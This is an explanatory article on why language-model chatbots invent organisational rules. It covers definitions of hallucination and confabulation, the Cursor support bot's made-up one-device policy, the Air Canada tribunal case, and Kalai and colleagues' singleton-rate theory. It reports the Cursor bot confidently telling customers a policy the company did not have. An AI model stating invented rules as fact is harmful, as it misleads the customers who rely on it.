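# Hallucination in language models: why general training does not teach an organisation's own rules

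## What hallucination is and how a model comes to answer

A large language model is a program that generates text after training on a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A model hallucinates when it makes a plausible statement that is false or that the material supplied to it does not support. Invented court cases and book titles are familiar examples, but a model can invent a rule just as easily.

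Companies, hospitals and public offices increasingly use chatbots to answer the public. Much of what people ask concerns the organisation's own rules, such as how long customers have to claim a refund, who may log in from where, or which permit a market stall needs. A chatbot may answer fluently with a rule that the organisation never made. The reason lies in where the content of an answer comes from.

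### From training text to an answer

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large general corpus. Developers collect and clean the text, much of it from the internet. The model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. The model predicts how a passage continues, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights to make the real one slightly more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text the way similar texts tend to continue.

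Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, reward the answers that people or other AI systems prefer, and give it tasks that a program can grade, such as mathematics and coding problems. Much of this training shapes how the model answers, including whether it follows instructions, keeps a suitable tone and admits ignorance. Neither pre-training nor post-training requires the model to learn a particular shop's refund terms.

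After training, a model's weights don't change until somebody trains it again. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights alone. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, points out that this knowledge can be incomplete or outdated, and is hard to correct without the expense of retraining. "Knowledge" is a loose term here. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use it for relevant information stored inside the model, and add that nobody can verify from the outside whether a missing fact is absent from the model or stored but inaccessible.

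The context is the text a model receives when it answers: the organisation's instructions, any documents, and the conversation so far. The model uses its weights and the context to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text. The software picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the context and repeats these steps until the answer is complete. None of the steps checks whether a statement is true, so the model produces a sentence about a refund period in the same way whether the period is real or not.

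A rule can therefore reach an answer only from the weights or the context. Some features of current chatbots work by adding to the context. A web search adds the text it returns. A memory feature stores notes about the user and supplies them again later; *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, a paper comparing model errors with human psychopathology, describes this kind of memory as explicit and under the user's control. Reasoning models add the intermediate steps they write before answering, but they derive those steps from what the weights and the context already held. If a shop's refund period is in neither place, longer reasoning can produce it only by luck.

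### Hallucination and confabulation

Researchers have not settled on one definition of hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the term for plausible falsehoods. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, also count fluent text that external evidence does not support. In one of their examples, a user asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and the model gives the right name but adds that the author completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail missing from the reference text. The date may well be correct, but it lacks grounding, i.e. a basis in an identified source. This second part of the definition applies only when there is a source to answer from, so a model that correctly names the capital of France with no document supplied would not be said to hallucinate.

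Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be confident to count as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues argue that it must, because a wrong answer that carries a warning gives the reader a reason to check it. On their view, a model that replies "I don't know" has not hallucinated. Such a reply is called an abstention, as is declining to answer. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence.

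Confabulation is a hallucination that fills a gap in knowledge with an invented answer, stated as if known. The word comes from psychiatry, where it refers to false memories that patients, some with dementia or brain injury, produce without meaning to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that it fits language models better than the usual term. In medicine, a hallucination is a sensory experience with no external stimulus. Models have no sensory experience, and calling their errors hallucinations suggests that they perceive things, and are perhaps conscious, when there is no evidence of either. Confabulation means mistakenly reconstructing something from existing material, which is closer to what a model does. Smith and colleagues concede that fewer people understand the word "confabulation".

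*Confabulation* (2024) gives further reasons for the change, arguing that "confabulation" is more considerate of people with mental illness and does not imply malicious intent. The paper also acknowledges that both words compare a program to a human patient. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* says the likeness is in observable behaviour, since the underlying mechanisms differ. NIST, the US standards institute, uses "confabulation" in its 2024 list of generative AI risks for nearly everything that others call hallucination, including output that departs from the input. Neither term has become standard, and Kim and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication".

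Researchers who use confabulation as a precise technical term define it differently. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*, limits it to claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that initialises the random choice among likely words. For example, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right answer and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues would classify most such errors differently. If rewording the question or changing the settings for the random choice produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", because the model evidently had the information. They use confabulation for errors that persist through every rewording they try, where the information is probably absent or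 inaccessible. Their definition seems to fit rules that a model never met in training better, because rewording a question about a company's refund period cannot bring out a figure the model never learned.

### Factuality and faithfulness

An answer is factual if it agrees with the world, and faithful if it agrees with the supplied context, even if that context is false. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an answer that is factual but unfaithful. A model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might well call this reply a hallucination, while one who works on general-knowledge questions might not.

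In a proposal that first appeared in 2025 and was revised in June 2026, they keep one definition and require everyone to state the assumptions behind it. An evaluator has to specify a reference world model, W, which determines what counts as true. It may be a document, a database, or the real world as far as some authoritative record describes it. A view function, V, determines how much of that world is available to the model when it answers. A conflict policy, P, determines which source takes precedence when two disagree. The evaluator then breaks the answer into separate claims and marks each one true, false or unknown. An answer y to an input x contains a hallucination if the verdict T(x, c), under the chosen W and P, is false for at least one claim c in y. The reply about Holmes is therefore a hallucination if the passage about Baker Street is the reference world, but not if the real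 world is the reference and takes precedence over the passage.

This definition is narrower than the common one in some respects. It excludes unknown claims, so the manuscript date of 1797 would not count as a hallucination if the reference world neither confirmed nor contradicted it. Liu, Gangal and colleagues also exclude errors in which a model had the facts right but chose a poor action.

They discuss the objection that hallucination is mainly a calibration problem, which would disappear if a model abstained when unsure. They reply that abstaining prevents the false statement but does not supply the missing fact. That seems right for a support chatbot, since a customer who hears "I don't know" has not been misled but still has no deadline. They admit that open-ended questions come without a complete reference world, and that choosing which source should take priority can be subjective.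 Both difficulties shrink when the question is about one organisation's rule, because the organisation is the authority on it and the reference is the version now in force.

### What makes an organisation's rule hard

An organisational rule is a rule that one organisation sets for its own dealings. It can differ from common practice and change without notice. Suppose a shop accepts returns within 21 days, or 45 days for members. Until last month the limit was 30 days, which is also the limit most shops in the training text give. A customer asks the shop's chatbot how long they have to return a coat.

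The number 21 is arbitrary. A model can get spelling largely right because spelling has patterns, so examples of some words help with others. Kalai and colleagues contrast this with arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. A refund period is close to that case. Knowing what a shop sells or how large it is does not show that the figure is 21 rather than 20 or 28, so the model must have been given the figure itself.

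A model often cannot have learned an organisation's own rules in training, because many of them sit in staff manuals, contracts or pages behind a login that collectors of public text cannot reach. Even a public rule may take up only one page among a great many from similar organisations with different rules, and training on those other pages makes a wrong answer more likely. For example, text about other shops makes "30 days" a very probable way to finish a sentence about returns, even when the shop in question has a different limit. The more uniform the common practice, the more strongly the model will favour it over the exception.

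Changes to a rule add to the difficulty. The shop changed its rule last month, which may be after the model's training text ends. Old copies of the page may remain on other websites, with nothing to show that they are out of date. The new rule may also leave unclear whether the 30 days still apply to a coat bought under the old limit, and only the shop can settle that.

Rules can also have exceptions, as the shop's return rule does for members. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, study rules about what an organisation's chatbot may say, such as a rule that a medical chatbot may help with appointments but must not diagnose. They split each rule into a trigger (when it applies), a scope (which part of the response it governs) and an effect (what it requires or forbids). For the shop's ordinary rule, the trigger is a customer's question about a return, the scope is the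 deadline stated in the reply, and the effect is to allow returns up to day 21. The trigger of the members' rule also requires the customer to be a member. Written rules often leave out the trigger, and customers ask about what they want to do without regard to where one rule ends and another begins, so a single request can fall under several rules. In the shop's case, a correct reply either gives both limits or first asks whether the customer is a member.

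The chatbot can get the answer wrong in four ways:

- The model never saw the rule. The shop's terms were absent from the training text and nobody put them in the context. The model gives the usual figure, 30 days, which is a confabulation.
- The model saw an old version. The training text, or a page that the shop forgot to update, gives the limit as it stood before last month. The model answers 30 days, and nothing about the answer is invented.
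- The rule was in the context, and the weights overrode it. The current terms are there to use, and the model still answers 30 days.
- The rule was in the context, and the model misapplied it. A member asks on day 30, and the chatbot replies that the 21-day limit has passed.

All but the last of these errors can produce the same words, "30 days", so a reader cannot identify the cause from the answer alone. But the remedy depends on the cause. Supplying the current terms addresses the error if the model never saw the rule or saw only an old version, but more is needed if the terms were already in the context.

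If the shop supplies the old page with last year's terms and the model repeats them, the answer is faithful to the page but false, which is the reverse of the Holmes example. The fault is then in the shop's documents.

Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, sort the causes of hallucination by the stage at which they arise: data, training or inference (when the trained model produces an answer). A rule that is missing from the training text, or out of date in it, is a data problem. When a model overrides or misapplies a rule it was given, the problem appears at inference. Training can also make a model tend to answer when it would do better to abstain, which can turn a gap in the data into a false statement.

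Overriding is one case of what researchers call a knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds, and the shop could meet all of them. The current terms in the context may contradict the 30 days in the weights. Two passages in the context may contradict each other, such as an old help page and the new terms. The weights may also hold several versions, so that differently worded questions bring out different figures. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider the choice between context and knowledge in the weights not only for simple facts but also for answering from retrieved documents and following rules.

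An organisation that wants a model's answer to include its own rule can change the context or the weights. Retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, means searching a document collection for passages and putting them in the context before the model answers. It doesn't change the weights, so if its rule changed, the shop would only have to replace a page in the collection.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, specific set of examples, which changes its weights. The shop might use a few hundred questions and answers about its terms. It would need to prepare new ones and train the model again whenever the terms changed.

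## Two support bots that stated rules their companies did not have

Articles about invented rules often cite two incidents, one at the software company that makes Cursor and one at Air Canada. In both, a support chatbot told a customer a rule, the customer believed it, and the company then said it had no such rule. The causes probably differed, because Cursor's bot ran on a language model and its reply looks like a confabulation, while Air Canada's bot probably did not use a language model.

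### Cursor's one-device rule

Cursor is a program that helps people write software with AI. The startup Anysphere launched it in 2023 and had reached $100 million in annual revenue by April 2025, as Goldman reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025). That month, users found that Cursor logged them out whenever they switched between devices, such as an office computer and a home one.

Users who asked customer support for an explanation got an email from "Sam" that described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. According to the news site eWeek, the email also said that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature". The company had not told customers that Sam was an AI bot.

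One user posted about the exchange on Reddit and on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Others there believed the policy was real, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Goldman mentions reports that some did, but nobody has published a count. The bot seems to have given the same answer more than once, since a New York Times story excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* says it told "several customers" about the change.

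Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, then replied in a Reddit post that NDTV reproduced. "We have no such policy," Truell wrote, adding that customers were free to use Cursor on multiple machines. The company had recently changed how it secured sessions, the records that keep devices logged in, and was investigating whether the change had made valid sessions expire. In a later comment on Hacker News, Truell said the logouts came from a timing fault on slow connections, which created extra sessions that displaced the real ones. The company also began to label AI replies to support emails, which gives customers a reason to check an answer but does not make the answer correct.

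Users' observations fit the technical explanation. In *Multiple Active Sessions Created When Logging In*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reported that a single login had opened more than ten sessions and logged out another device. Others found that the problem stopped when they went back from Cursor version 0.48.9 to 0.48.7. One user was logged out of a second Cursor window on the same computer, which a fault in session handling could cause but a limit of one device per subscription would not.

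### Why the reply looks like a confabulation

The customers had described a real event and asked why it happened. The cause was a bug that the company had not yet diagnosed when Sam replied. Pretraining could not have taught the model about the bug, and probably no support document explained it. The best available answer was that support did not know the cause and would pass the question to an engineer.

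A device limit would have explained the logouts that customers saw, if the rule had been real. Many software licences and subscription services limit the number of devices on an account, and providers often give security as the reason. Text about such limits is common on the internet, so a model is likely to complete an explanation of an unexpected logout with a device limit, much as it is likely to complete a sentence about returns with "30 days".

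Some users drew much the same conclusion for themselves. In *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, another thread on Cursor's forum, people who had been logged out received a one-line reply that they should not use Cursor on multiple devices simultaneously. Several then complained about this as a policy. "What's with this rule?" one asked, and another called it unnecessarily restrictive for people who use a Mac by day and a Windows laptop in the evening. None of them mentioned an email from Sam. A deliberate restriction seemed the natural explanation for the logouts and the short reply. The program was already behaving as if the rule existed, which may be why so few people doubted Sam's email.

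### The limit that nobody had written down

The rule in Sam's email did not exist, as news reports generally state, but the forum shows that the company did have a looser limit, which replies described in different ways. In *Device limit for a Pro account*, dajiahuo (2025) asked in February how many devices a paid account could use. The forum's list of related threads shows that others had been asking since at least November 2024, and some of their questions had thousands of views.

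The replies in those threads do not agree:

- In *Can I use one Pro account across multiple computers?*, last active in November 2024, the reply was that there were no restrictions.
- In *2nd Computer on PRO license?*, last active in March 2025, a reply on the company's behalf confirmed a limit on how many devices could be logged in at once. Asked for the terms, the same person did not believe the limit was "explicitly written anywhere", because it might change with feedback from users. Later replies put the maximum at three devices, with a warning that simultaneous use might look like abuse.
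- In *Clarification on Device Usage Limits for Cursor Pro Account*, last active on April 8, 2025, the answer was "at least 2/3 devices", again with a warning that simultaneous use could lead to a restricted account.

During the logouts, a reply in the auto-logout thread confirmed that customers could use Cursor on only "one machine at a time". It added that the company wanted to support people who own several machines, and that recent changes had unintentionally caused the logouts.

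All of the replies allowed a customer to have Cursor on a second computer, and Sam's rule did not. But "one machine at a time" is similar to "one device per subscription". If Anysphere had put forum replies or similar support notes in the bot's context, the model might have turned the first into the second. The error would then be a misstatement of supplied material rather than a confabulation. The phrase "core security feature" could also have come from such material, since the company had just made a change meant to improve session security. But the model could have produced the phrase without it, because security is the usual justification for a device limit.

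Confabulation is still the simpler explanation, since it requires only a puzzling event and a familiar kind of rule that could explain it, but the public evidence can't confirm it. Anysphere has not published which model wrote the email, what instructions the model had, or which documents, if any, it could draw on. The AI Incident Database lists the model's developer as unknown, and Anysphere did not respond when Fortune magazine, which published Goldman's article, asked for comment.

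Several customers heard of the same rule, so Sam's answer seems to have been fairly stable. That fits Kim and colleagues' definition of confabulation better than the one in the 2024 *Nature* paper. But a misleading sentence that the bot received with every question could also cause a stable error, so the repetition is only weak evidence of what went wrong.

### Air Canada's 90-day claim

The Air Canada incident is much better documented because it went to a tribunal. The facts below come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

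Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by sending a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

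The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to another page of the website, titled "Bereavement travel". That page contradicted the chatbot's answer by ruling out requests made after the customer had travelled.

Moffatt relied on the chatbot and bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 (all amounts are in Canadian dollars), then a return ticket for $845.38. An Air Canada employee had estimated by telephone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee had mentioned claiming it afterwards. Moffatt applied for the bereavement fare on November 17, less than a week after the chat, and spent the following months emailing the airline to try to get the money. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. A representative admitted that the chatbot had given "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page,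 and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

On February 14, 2024, the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The damages were meant to cover the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the $979.48 that two bereavement tickets would have cost with taxes and charges. (The tribunal put the amount paid at $1,630.36. The two ticket prices in its decision add up to $1,640.36, so the award seems to be $10 too low.)

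### Why the case is not evidence about language models

Many writers have since described the case as a language model inventing a policy. Goldman's article on Cursor mentions "Air Canada's AI chatbot" as an earlier example of the same problem. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (July 2026) discusses confabulation by AI chatbots and identifies Moffatt's case as the moment the legal risk became clear.

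The tribunal made no finding about how Air Canada's chatbot worked. In paragraph 14 of the decision, tribunal member Christopher Rivers noted that the airline had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. He gave only a general description of a chatbot, as an automated system that responds to what a person types on a website, and recorded that both sides implicitly accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee. The law firm McMillan pointed out this gap in *A Word of Caution*, its note on the case. The bot may have been rule-based, matching keywords in a question to answers that people had written in advance. In that case, the mistake could have been an inaccurate or outdated script.

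An Air Canada spokesperson later said outside the tribunal that the company had developed the chatbot before generative AI was available, according to *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine.

A spokesperson's remark is weaker evidence than a technical record, and companies could already buy access to language models in 2022. But the other known facts are consistent with the remark. Moffatt's chat took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few companies used a language model to answer customers. The reply had a link, emphasised text and the name of a particular form, as one would expect in a prepared answer. The airline's plan to "update" the chatbot also fits a script that someone could edit, although a company might describe changes to an AI system the same way.

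If the airline's account is right, somebody wrote the 90-day rule into the chatbot's script and the chatbot displayed it as written, so two of the company's own texts contained different versions of the same rule. Nobody has published where the 90 days came from. It might have been an earlier version of the bereavement policy, the deadline for another kind of refund, or a drafting mistake.

A better language model would not have removed this fault. A modern model could have repeated the 90-day rule faithfully if its source was the chatbot's script. If it had both texts in its context, it would have had no obvious basis for choosing the one the airline meant to honour. The case is therefore evidence about how companies maintain their documents, not about how often or why language models invent rules. A company that thought a language model had invented the rule might replace the model and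 leave the contradictory page in place.

### What an investigator would need

The two replies would have looked much alike to a customer, because each was a confident statement of a specific rule from an official support channel. To find the cause of either one, an investigator would need records that only the company or the bot's supplier is likely to hold.

The investigator would first ask how the bot produced its reply. If the bot was rule-based, its logs should show which script the customer's question triggered, and the reply should match that script word for word. The script's editing history would then show who wrote that text and when. In the Air Canada case, these records would probably have been enough to establish how the bot produced its reply.

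To check whether a language model was given the rule it stated, an investigator needs the complete context for that reply, including the company's instructions, any passages that a search retrieved, and the earlier messages. A transcript of the conversation leaves out most of this. The company has to save the context when the bot answers. Rebuilding it months later is unreliable because the company may have edited its help pages and rewritten the instructions by then.

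| What the saved context contains | Likely cause of the false rule | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | Confabulation | Add the rule, or have the bot pass such questions to a person |
| The false rule itself | An outdated or mistaken document or instruction | Correct or delete the text |
| The correct rule and a contradictory one | Disagreement between the company's own sources | Decide which rule applies and remove the other |
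| Only the correct rule | The model overrode or misapplied it | Test other instructions or another model |

The first row needs a further check if the bot searches a document collection, because the rule may have been missing from the collection or the search may have failed to find it. The same distinction matters for New York City's business chatbot. Telling the two apart requires the collection as it stood when the bot answered, since the list of retrieved passages shows only what reached the model.

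Repeating the exchange can help when the saved context is ambiguous. Suppose the context in the Cursor case contained a forum reply about using "one machine at a time". The investigator could ask the same model the same question many times, both with and without that reply in the context. If the one-device rule appeared only when the reply was present, the model had probably distorted the reply. If the rule appeared about equally often either way, it more likely came from the model's weights. The test requires the exact model version and settings, because a newer version might answer differently.

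The investigator also needs the company's real rule as it stood on the day of the reply. Air Canada's was on its bereavement page. For Cursor, the forum replies gave several versions of a device limit that, by the company's own account, was probably not written down anywhere. Sam may have had no document to consult, and an investigator would have had to ask the company for the rule before judging how far the email departed from it.

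## The birthday test: false answers about facts rare or absent in training

In May 2025 researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. They told the model to give a date only if it knew the answer. In three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so all three dates were wrong. Kalai and colleagues begin *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with this trial.

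Three attempts are too few to estimate an error rate, but the changing dates suggest that the model was guessing. Such wrong and arbitrary answers are confabulations by the 2024 *Nature* paper's definition. Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave the wrong title and year, although ChatGPT named the right university.

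Their theory explains why pretraining produces false answers even if every sentence in the training text is true. Only part of the theory applies to an organisation's own rules, such as a shop's refund period.

### From generating text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues start with a set of plausible strings, meaning pieces of text that are not gibberish, and divide it into valid strings (V) and errors (E). A correct birthday and "I don't know" are both valid. They assume that all the training text is valid. Real training text contains mistakes, which would probably raise the error rate, but the assumption lets them show that those mistakes are not the only cause of a model's errors.

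Each string x has probability p(x) in the source of the training examples, and the trained model generates it with probability p̂(x). The model's error rate, err, is the sum of p̂(x) over all strings in E.

A second task, Is-It-Valid, is to decide whether a given string is valid. Half of the test strings come from the training source, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task by comparing p̂(x), the probability it assigns to string x, with 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If p̂(x) is higher, the string counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. The threshold is the probability each error would have if the model spread all its probability evenly over the errors.

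An inequality connects the two tasks:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err_iiv is the misclassification rate, i.e. the share of test strings that this classifier gets wrong.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors. It is small for birthdays, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one.
- δ measures miscalibration. If A is the set of strings above the threshold, δ is the gap between p̂(A), the probability that the model generates a string in A, and p(A), the probability that the training source produces one.

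If a stranger's birthday is missing from the training text, and "I don't know" is excluded as an answer for now, there is one valid string and there are 364 errors. A model with no information about the birthday gives every date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all 365 dates. It classifies every error correctly but misclassifies the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No string is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

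The factor of 2 arises because half the test strings are valid and half are errors. An error above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it adds more than twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are valid strings that it rejects. A calibrated model puts as much total probability below the threshold as the training source does. Valid strings account for at most |V|/|E| of this total, because the model gives each one at most 1/|E|, and errors account for the rest.

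The inequality lets researchers apply what they know about classification mistakes to text generation. Some mistakes occur because there is no pattern to learn, as with birthdays, and others because a model represents a problem badly, as can happen with counting letters. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and found one. Reasoning helped because the prompt contained the word R1 needed to examine, but the question about Kalai's birthday didn't contain the date.

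### Why ordinary training keeps δ small

Some models never make an error, so the inequality has to allow for them. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, describes three such models.

A perfect model generates every string exactly as often as the training source does. It makes no errors and δ is 0, but it would have to encode everything in the source, including what is missing from its training sample.

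A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors either. It gives that string a probability of 100%, but the string is probably rare in the training text, so δ is close to 1 and the inequality no longer implies that the model makes errors.

The last model only repeats valid statements from its training data. In the lecture notes, the data contain every valid statement, so δ is 0. Suppose instead that the data contain statements that make up only 80% of the source's probability. The model then assigns those statements a total probability of 100% instead of 80%, so δ is 0.2.

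Pretraining works against the last two models because it minimises the cross-entropy loss, which falls when the model gives more probability to text that really occurs. This loss is the average of −log p̂(x) over text from the source. Suppose a model gives the set A a total probability of 70%, but only 60% of real text falls in A. If we multiply every probability in A by 1 + α and rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1, the slope of the loss at α = 0 is p̂(A) − p(A), or 0.1. Because the slope is positive, a slightly negative α would lower the loss. The loss can reach a minimum only when the two figures agree, which means that δ is 0. This argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment and that training gets close to a minimum.

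This kind of calibration is weaker than the usual kind, in which confidence matches accuracy. It compares only totals at a single threshold, so a model that spread its probability evenly over all strings would pass without having learned anything. Some evidence suggests that base models also meet stricter standards. Charts in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 show that the base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training.

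### The singleton rate

To get a figure for birthdays from the inequality, Kalai and colleagues need to know how many birthdays were missing from the training data, which they estimate from the facts that appeared once. A singleton is a question that appears with an answer other than "I don't know" exactly once among the N training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N.

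The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose that in a random sample of 100 birthday notices, 20 concern people who appear in no other notice. Comparing each notice with the other 99 would find somebody new 20 times out of 100, so about 20% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next notice will concern somebody new. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass, because it is the total probability of everything absent from the sample.

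Theorem 2 of the 2025 paper applies the estimate to "arbitrary facts". In this setting each question has one correct answer, and chance picks it from the possible answers with equal probability and independently of the other questions. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term with N accounts for chance variation in the sample.

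If the singleton rate is 0.20 and N is 100 million, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so the error rate is at least about 0.18 − δ. With a million examples, the third term grows to about 0.12 and the bound falls to about 0.08 − δ. With 10,000 examples, the bound is negative, so it gives no information.

The main step of the proof concerns questions that the training data never answered. Their correct answers cannot have affected the model, so we can treat them as drawn at random after training. Whatever the model does, its expected misclassification rate on such a question is one half. Doubling that rate gives 1, so the model's errors add up to roughly the whole missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

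Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound is close to the best possible. They describe a calibrated algorithm that memorises every answer in its training data. On other questions it outputs "I don't know" as often as the source does, and otherwise picks an answer at random. In the worked case its error rate is at most about 0.201.

That algorithm makes no mistakes about singletons, the birthdays that appear exactly once in training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* summarises its result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The theorem uses the singletons only to estimate how many other birthdays are missing from the training data, so it doesn't imply that the model must get the singletons wrong.

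Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version in *Nature*, compare several kinds of fact. Most country capitals appear many times in training text, so their singleton rate is about zero and the bound predicts no errors. Models do rarely get capitals wrong. Dates in obituaries and details from the notes of a town meeting may appear only once. Many local regulations and organisational rules are probably more like the town meeting details than the capitals.

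References to books and articles fit the pattern less well. Authors and publishers list them in many places, so few should be singletons, yet invented references are a well-known kind of hallucination. A neural network may be a worse way to store titles than a database, according to the revised paper. A model might therefore still misstate a rule that appears on many web pages.

### Experiments with rare facts

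Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether false output rises with the singleton rate. They call a fact that appears once a "monofact". They began with bigram models, simple programs that choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained these on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, and set the monofact rate by repeating some records more than others. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The models also became less calibrated, which is why the error rate could stay below the monofact rate without breaking the bound.

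They then fine-tuned four small models from the older T5 and GPT-2 families on invented biographies. The monofact rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and models trained on data with lower rates hallucinated less.

In another experiment, the researchers made calibration worse on purpose. Near the end of training they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times, which made the model overconfident about them. In the smallest model, with a monofact rate of about 28%, hallucination fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about level, though it would have kept improving slightly without the repetition. This supports the role of δ in the theory, since the model produced fewer false statements even though the same facts were missing. But late repetition increased hallucination in the GPT-2 models, whose general design is closer to that of current chatbots, while early repetition reduced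 it by 8–10%.

Miao and Kearns found no stable numerical formula, so they treat the bound as a guide to the direction of the effects. Kalai and Vempala, who developed the theory, reviewed the paper for the journal, so a test by people less connected to the theory would be useful. The repetition method makes the model more likely to state what it has already learned, but it can't add a missing fact, so it would not help a customer who asks about a refund period that was not in the training data.

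Models can also give false answers about facts that the training text contains but rarely mentions. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) compares accuracy on factual questions with the number of pretraining documents that mention the people or things in both the question and its answer. Accuracy rose with the number of documents, and the paper reports evidence that the relationship is causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimates that models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training text.

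That estimate is four years old and newer models know much more, so it doesn't show how large a model would have to be today. The link with document counts is more useful here because it suggests that a model may fail to learn an organisation's rule from a single public page, even if its training text included that page. The paper also found that retrieval made accuracy less dependent on the pretraining data.

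### From birthdays to refund periods

Theorem 2 can't be used to predict how often a chatbot will be wrong about a private rule, because its error rate is an average over questions, weighted by how often they occur in training. A question about a rule that exists only in a staff manual has almost no weight in that average, so a model could have a low error rate overall and still get the rule wrong every time. In the revised paper, Kalai and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that training questions match the ones a model later receives. They expect more errors when the questions don't match, but cannot say how many more.

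The bound also concerns base models, but customers use post-trained models, and post-training can make δ large. If δ is more than 0.18 in the worked case, the bound no longer rules out an error rate of zero.

Refund periods also break the assumption that every possible answer is equally likely. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues criticise a similar assumption in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the first version of the theory. Some unseen statements are much more plausible than others. If all were equally likely to be true, and true ones were very rare, a model could almost never say anything both new and correct. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose new materials and changes to DNA sequences, and found that more monofacts in the training data led to more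 correct discoveries. On their account, discoveries and hallucinations both come from the missing mass.

If a model's plausible new statements have an average probability γ of being true, it can expect γ/(1 − γ) true statements for each false one. At γ = 1/2, it can expect one discovery per hallucination.

Suppose that 60% of the shops in the training text accept returns for 30 days. If a model guesses "30 days" for many shops about which it has no other information, it will be right about 60% of the time, far more often than if it guessed strangers' birthdays.

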